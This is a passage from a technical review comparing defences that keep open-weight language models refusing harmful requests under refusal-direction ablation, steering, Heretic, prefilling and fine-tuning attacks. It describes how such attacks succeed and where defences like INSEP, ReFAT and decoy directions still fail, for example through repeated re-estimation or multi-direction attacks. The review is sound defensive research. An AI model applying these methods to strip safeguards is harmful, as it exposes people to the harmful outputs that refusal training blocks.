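One untested attack, adjusting the steering strength, would probably not defeat the FJLT models or the Llama-2 Bottleneck, because they also resist ablation. Not testing attacks that use several directions is a more serious omission, because safety training seems to produce, in ordinary models, many directions an attacker could use, and the defended models have had more safety training.

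An attacker who knows where the projection is could concentrate on the parts of the model it doesn't restrict. The existing attack happens to cover part of this, because it tries many layers, including some after the Bottleneck. It doesn't cover an attacker who changes or removes the projection, which anyone with the weights can do.

Retraining is the hardest condition. If a modest amount of fine-tuning removes refusal from any open-weight model, every defence fails, and a test that records only whether the attack succeeds cannot distinguish between them. The test should therefore measure how much each attack requires to succeed, as Bhagoji and colleagues did for images. A fair comparison would give the same attacker equal computing time on the original model, the fine-tuned control and the defended model. It would report how much time and how many examples the attacker needed to break each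 one, counting only harmful answers coherent enough to use.

A defence that forced attackers to retrain a model instead of averaging a few hundred activations would make attacks somewhat harder. Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to undo the fine-tuning used in projection defences, so it is unknown how much harder they make attacks.

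## Protecting refusal without reducing the dimension

Several recent defences serve the same purpose as the projections but keep all the dimensions of every activation. If they work, refusal can be protected without removing dimensions. How they work may also help explain what the projected models learn.

### Training the model under attack

One approach is to train the model to refuse harmful requests even when the refusal direction is removed from its activations. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) does this with a fine-tuning method called ReFAT. For each training batch, ReFAT recomputes the direction from random samples of harmful and harmless instructions, then removes it from the activations of the harmful ones, so the model has to learn to recognise harmful requests by other means.

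Their version of ablation sets the component along r̂ to its average for harmless prompts instead of to zero. In the toy model of the first section, this would change the component from 10 to 5 for every harmful prompt. In early trials, zeroing the component badly degraded the models, perhaps because it produced activations unlike any they normally process.

Yu and colleagues expected this training to also help against jailbreak prompts. In three chat models, they measured how four kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, changed the activations of harmful requests. The average change pointed away from the refusal direction far more than expected by chance. When they restored the component along r̂ to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the jailbreaks stopped working.

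The Llama-2 Bottleneck model resists activation addition, but GCG succeeds against it about as often as against the original model. If GCG normally works by suppressing a refusal signal, the Bottleneck model probably still has one that a prompt can suppress, even though subtracting the difference-in-means vector no longer suppresses it.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies a similar idea to the weights. Each training step removes the refusal direction from one layer's weights at a time and finds the layer where its removal makes harmful answers most likely. It then computes the weight change that would make those answers less likely in the model with that layer edited, and applies that change to the unedited model. A second loss keeps refusals likely.

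On Gemma3-1B-IT, ART reduced the success of abliteration on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, from 93% to 49%. This was a demanding test, because the attack counted as successful on a request if removing the refusal direction from any single layer worked. When the attacker also prefilled the model's answer with an agreeable opening, success fell only from 96% to 67%. ART raised refusals of harmless Alpaca prompts from 0% to 11%.

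On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART lowered abliteration's success rate by 34 percentage points but did nothing against harmful fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues then combined it with TAR, a defence trained against simulated fine-tuning attacks. With both defences, abliteration still succeeded on 67% of requests and fine-tuning on 43%.

### A decoy for the attacker's estimate

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, mislead the attacker's estimate instead of retraining the model. They rewire a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the residual stream. Each rewired neuron reads the activation's component along the refusal direction, a, and writes a vector of length

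s β a² σ(βa)

along a decoy direction perpendicular to it. Here s and β are adjustable strengths, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The researchers optimise the decoy directions against a simulated ablation attack, with further losses that preserve refusals and ordinary answers.

Suppose s and β are both 1, and a is 4 for a harmful prompt and 1 for a harmless one. The neuron writes 15.7 along the decoy for the harmful prompt and 0.7 for the harmless one. The two prompts then differ by 3 along the refusal direction and by 15 along the decoy. The difference-in-means vector therefore has a cosine of only about 0.2 with the refusal direction, and an attacker who deletes that vector removes mostly the decoy.

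The earlier argument against decoys still applies at the place where the attacker computed the difference-in-means vector, because deleting that vector makes the averages there equal in every direction, including the refusal direction. But the attacker estimates the vector on the intact model. Once the ablation is in place, later layers may write new refusal signal without the matching amount of decoy. If the new gap is 3 along the refusal direction alone, deleting the same vector leaves about 96% of it. This mismatch is probably why the defence works, and it suggests that an attacker should estimate the direction again after the first ablation.

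The results fit this explanation. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the decoys reduced the average success of standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. But when the attacker re-estimated the direction up to eight times, keeping the earlier ablations in place, success reached 65%. Heretic, a public tool that searches for weight edits that remove refusal, succeeded on 18% of requests after 200 trials, compared with 88.7% on the undefended model. An attack that removed 16 directions at once succeeded on 39%, compared with 4% for one direction.

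The model lost little capability in these tests. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.1% to 66.8%, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that it answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 7.89 to 7.38 out of 10. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single GPU.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested a released ReFAT model under the same conditions. Standard ablation succeeded on only 4.4% of requests, because the model had been trained under that form of ablation. Heretic, which searches more widely, still succeeded on 85.3%. The model also answered only 60.4% of the XSTest prompts.

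Each decoy needs a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction, so decoys depend on spare dimensions. A large activation space therefore helps the defender here, contrary to the argument that it mainly helps attackers. Purely linear edits did badly. Rotating the refusal direction, for example, left attack success at 68% once the attacker recomputed the direction. This is expected, because any linear map W transforms the difference-in-means vector r = μ − ν in the same way as the activations (Wμ − Wν = Wr).

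### Closing the gap between the averages

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues proposed, goes after the difference from which the attacker estimates the refusal direction. For each layer, they project the activations onto r̂ and calculate

d = (gap between the two averages)² / (variance of the harmful group + variance of the harmless group)

The variances count only scatter along r̂. Dividing by them prevents the model from lowering d simply by shrinking all its activations.

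Training repeats the following steps 150 times:

1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and select the 64 of each kind that are easiest to tell apart.
2. Recompute r̂ from the selected prompts, as an attacker would.
3. Change the weights to lower d in the layer where it is highest.
4. In the same update, preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless prompts, and train it to refuse even after an agreeable opening.

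The weight changes have a rank of at most 32. This limits how training can alter each weight matrix, but the activations keep all their dimensions.

The table shows what happens to the refusal direction in Llama-3.2-1B. AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Harm is a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how fully the answers comply with harmful requests. Unlike the difference in means, the best linear direction accounts for how the activations scatter.

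| Measurement | Original | INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between the averages | 5.06 | 0.05 |
| AUC along the difference in means | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| AUC along the best linear direction | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Harm after ablating the difference in means | 0.540 | 0.032 |
| Harm after ablating the best linear direction | 0.395 | 0.036 |

A linear classifier can still detect harmfulness almost perfectly. This doesn't contradict the theorem behind LEACE, which applies only when the groups' averages are exactly equal. Suppose the averages differ by 0.2 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 2, and by 0.1 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference-in-means vector points mainly along the first coordinate, where the groups overlap, so it gives an AUC of only about 0.54. The second coordinate alone separates the groups almost perfectly.

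In the original model, the best linear direction already separates the prompts at the first layer, before the model has processed them for refusal. Brugere and colleagues conclude that this direction reflects what the prompt is about rather than the decision to refuse. The harm scores support this conclusion, because ablating the direction barely affects the defended model. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor test of a defence against steering. The FJLT version of Qwen2 similarly resisted both attacks strongly, although its probe accuracy barely fell.

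Over four training runs on the same model, INSEP reduced the average gap along r̂ from 2.13 to 0.09 and raised the standard deviation along it from 0.39 to 1.33.

As a control, the researchers also trained models with parts of the training objective removed. On Qwen2.5-7B, harm after ablation was 0.80 with no defence, 0.43 after training only on the behaviour losses with randomly selected prompts, and 0.05 with the full method. About half the improvement therefore came from further safety training alone. Similarly, fine-tuning alone gave more than half the gain on Llama-2 in the projection experiments.

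Dropping only the loss on harmless answers reduced harm after ablation further, to 0.03, but the resulting models refused 29% of harmless prompts and wrote coherent text only 59% of the time. The FJLT models also train without harmless prompts, but their fine-tuned controls kept most of their abilities on the same data.

### Seven defences under the same attacks

The comparison that accompanies INSEP covers INSEP, ReFAT, ART and four other methods: AMRA, Truong's method of replacing the refusal signal with random aliases; representation rerouting (RR), also known as Circuit Breakers; latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains the model against optimised changes to its activations; and Booster, which is designed to counter harmful fine-tuning. It includes neither projection defence.

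The eight base models range from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen3-14B. Three of the five attacks start from the same set of contrasting prompts. Ordinary ablation deletes the difference-in-means direction, affine concept editing (ACE) deletes it and adds an offset, and a self-organising map (SOM) finds several local directions to delete. The other two attacks are Heretic and prefilling.

Each defence has three trained versions. Each of the first three attacks runs with three seeds on every version, and Heretic and prefilling run once on every version, which makes 33 harm measurements for each defence on each base model. The table gives average harm across the base models. The last column gives the lowest score on any base model, without an attack, among three measures: the share of answers that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless prompts that the model does not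 refuse.

| Defence | Ablation | ACE | SOM | Heretic | Prefilling | Worst behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 | 0.897 |
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.783 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.126 | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.170 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 | 0.132 |
| RR | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 | 0.621 |
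| ART | 0.368 | 0.386 | 0.351 | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.671 |
| Booster | 0.353 | 0.387 | 0.229 | 0.645 | 0.273 | 0.103 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.518 | 0.704 | 0.503 | 0.928 |

INSEP has the lowest harm under the ablation, SOM and Heretic attacks. LAT does better against ACE and prefilling, but on Llama-3.2-1B it refuses 87% of harmless prompts. AMRA's low average harm is also misleading, because on Gemma-2-2B only 17% of its answers address the question.

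INSEP is weakest on Mistral-7B, where harm after ablation is still 0.32. SOM is the most effective attack against INSEP on four of the eight models. This result fits the concern about attacks that use several directions, because INSEP's loss reduces separation along only one direction at a time.

The poor results for ReFAT and ART should be read with some caution. In Brugere and colleagues' tests, ReFAT does worse than no defence under every attack except Heretic, but the released ReFAT model resisted ablation well when Muhamed and colleagues tested it. Brugere and colleagues reimplemented ReFAT from its description, applied it to different models and used a different measure of harm. The choice of model alone can matter a lot. When Muhamed and colleagues trained ReFAT themselves, the success rate of ablation ranged from 0% on Yi-1.5-9B to 57.6% on Mistral-7B.

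ART may have been at a disadvantage on six of the eight models. Brugere and colleagues trained it with low-rank weight changes and found that its published learning rate was too low for that method, but they adjusted the rate only for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Tuning also changed the results for other defences. The researchers scored safety and usefulness together by multiplying three numbers: one minus average harm, the lowest behaviour score, and the share of MMLU accuracy retained. A search over 100 configurations on Qwen2.5-7B raised RR's score from 0.46 to 0.76. INSEP's best configuration raised its score from 0.86 to 0.95, so it still led.

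INSEP reduced capability modestly on the measures used. MMLU accuracy fell by 3.3 to 3.8 percentage points on four of the eight models and did not fall on the others. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by less than 7 points on seven models, but from 10% to 22% on Phi-4. The comparison includes no mathematics or coding test, so it doesn't test whether INSEP avoids the kind of loss that the FJLT models had on GSM8K.

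Some attacks still work against INSEP. By default it protects only the last prompt token, and worst-case harm on Llama-3.2-1B rose to 0.33 when the attacker also searched the four preceding positions. Training on all five positions lowered this to 0.13 but took 500 steps instead of 150. INSEP also barely reduced harm after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning (0.717, compared with 0.727 without any defence).

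The attackers' prompts also came largely from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts, which could favour the defence. However, in a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B, the direction was estimated from an unrelated set of prompts, and harm was still only 0.033. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches for new directions by gradient descent on the defended model.

### A bottleneck at the last step

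A bottleneck can also be a stage of any dimension that every computation must pass through. Safety Bottleneck Regularization, presented at ICML 2026, constrains the last step of generation to protect a model against harmful fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can alter any layer, so a defence that protects some weights leaves the others free to compensate. But all these changes can affect the next token only through the final activation, from which the model computes its token scores. Suppose a constraint keeps that activation within a distance δ of the one that produced a refusal. If the final linear map stays fixed, the difference between the scores of two tokens, such as "I" and "Sure", can change by at most

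‖w₁ − w₂‖ δ

where w₁ and w₂ are the vectors that the map uses to score those tokens. A small enough δ keeps the refusal token ahead, however the earlier layers have changed. The final activation can keep all 4,096 dimensions, because the protection comes from its position.

This reasoning doesn't apply to the Bottleneck of Teo and colleagues, because they insert their layer after the first of 32 layers and a steering attacker can edit the activations after it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also leave out a fine-tuning constraint, although a company that fine-tunes models for customers can enforce one.

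### Comparison with projection

The next table compares the defences against steering and refusal removal. The capability losses come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | What it alters | What happens to the refusal direction | Attacks tested | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FJLT | Queries and keys of one head in some or all layers, then the weights | Weakened on Llama-2, but can still induce refusals | Activation addition, ablation, GCG | GSM8K accuracy falls by 66–92% of its original value on three 7B models |
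| Bottleneck | The residual stream after the first layer, then the weights | Weakened on Llama-2, but can still induce refusals | Activation addition, ablation, GCG | GSM8K accuracy falls by 10–13% of its original value on Llama-2 and Gemma-1.1, and by 66% on Qwen2 |
| ReFAT | The weights, by training under ablation | Made less necessary | Ablation, Heretic, several kinds of jailbreak prompt | Answers to XSTest prompts fall from 94.8% to 60.4% on Llama-3-8B |
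| ART | The weights, by training against edited copies | Made less necessary | Abliteration, Heretic, prefilling, fine-tuning | Refusals of Alpaca prompts rise from 0% to 11% on Gemma3-1B |
| Decoy directions | A few MLP neurons | The attacker's estimate moves to a decoy | Repeated ablation, Heretic, several kinds of jailbreak prompt | MMLU falls from 68.1% to 66.8% on Llama-3-8B |
| INSEP | The weights, by low-rank changes | Hidden, because the averages almost coincide | Ablation, ACE, SOM, Heretic, prefilling, fine-tuning | MMLU falls by up to 3.8 points across eight models |

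The decoy method and INSEP both protect refusal from a standard ablation attack while the residual stream keeps all its dimensions, so this protection evidently does not require fewer dimensions. Projection could still have a separate benefit, since none of these tests includes a projected model.

The projected models seem to have more in common with ReFAT than with INSEP. Adding the difference-in-means vector still makes them refuse many more harmless requests, so their average activations for harmful and harmless requests have not converged as they do under INSEP. Both ReFAT and the projection defences train the model to refuse while its normal computation is disrupted. ReFAT removes the component that matters most for refusal, whereas a random projection disturbs everything the chosen head computes. This broader disruption may partly explain why the FJLT models lose so much mathematical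 ability.

A direct test would train the same Llama-2 model on the same data with ReFAT's or INSEP's objective, with and without the Bottleneck. If the strongest attack worked equally well in both cases, the targeted objective alone would be the better choice, because it leaves the rest of the computation alone. Measuring the gap and scatter along r̂ in the existing projected models would take less work, and would show whether their retraining hid the refusal direction or taught them to refuse without it.
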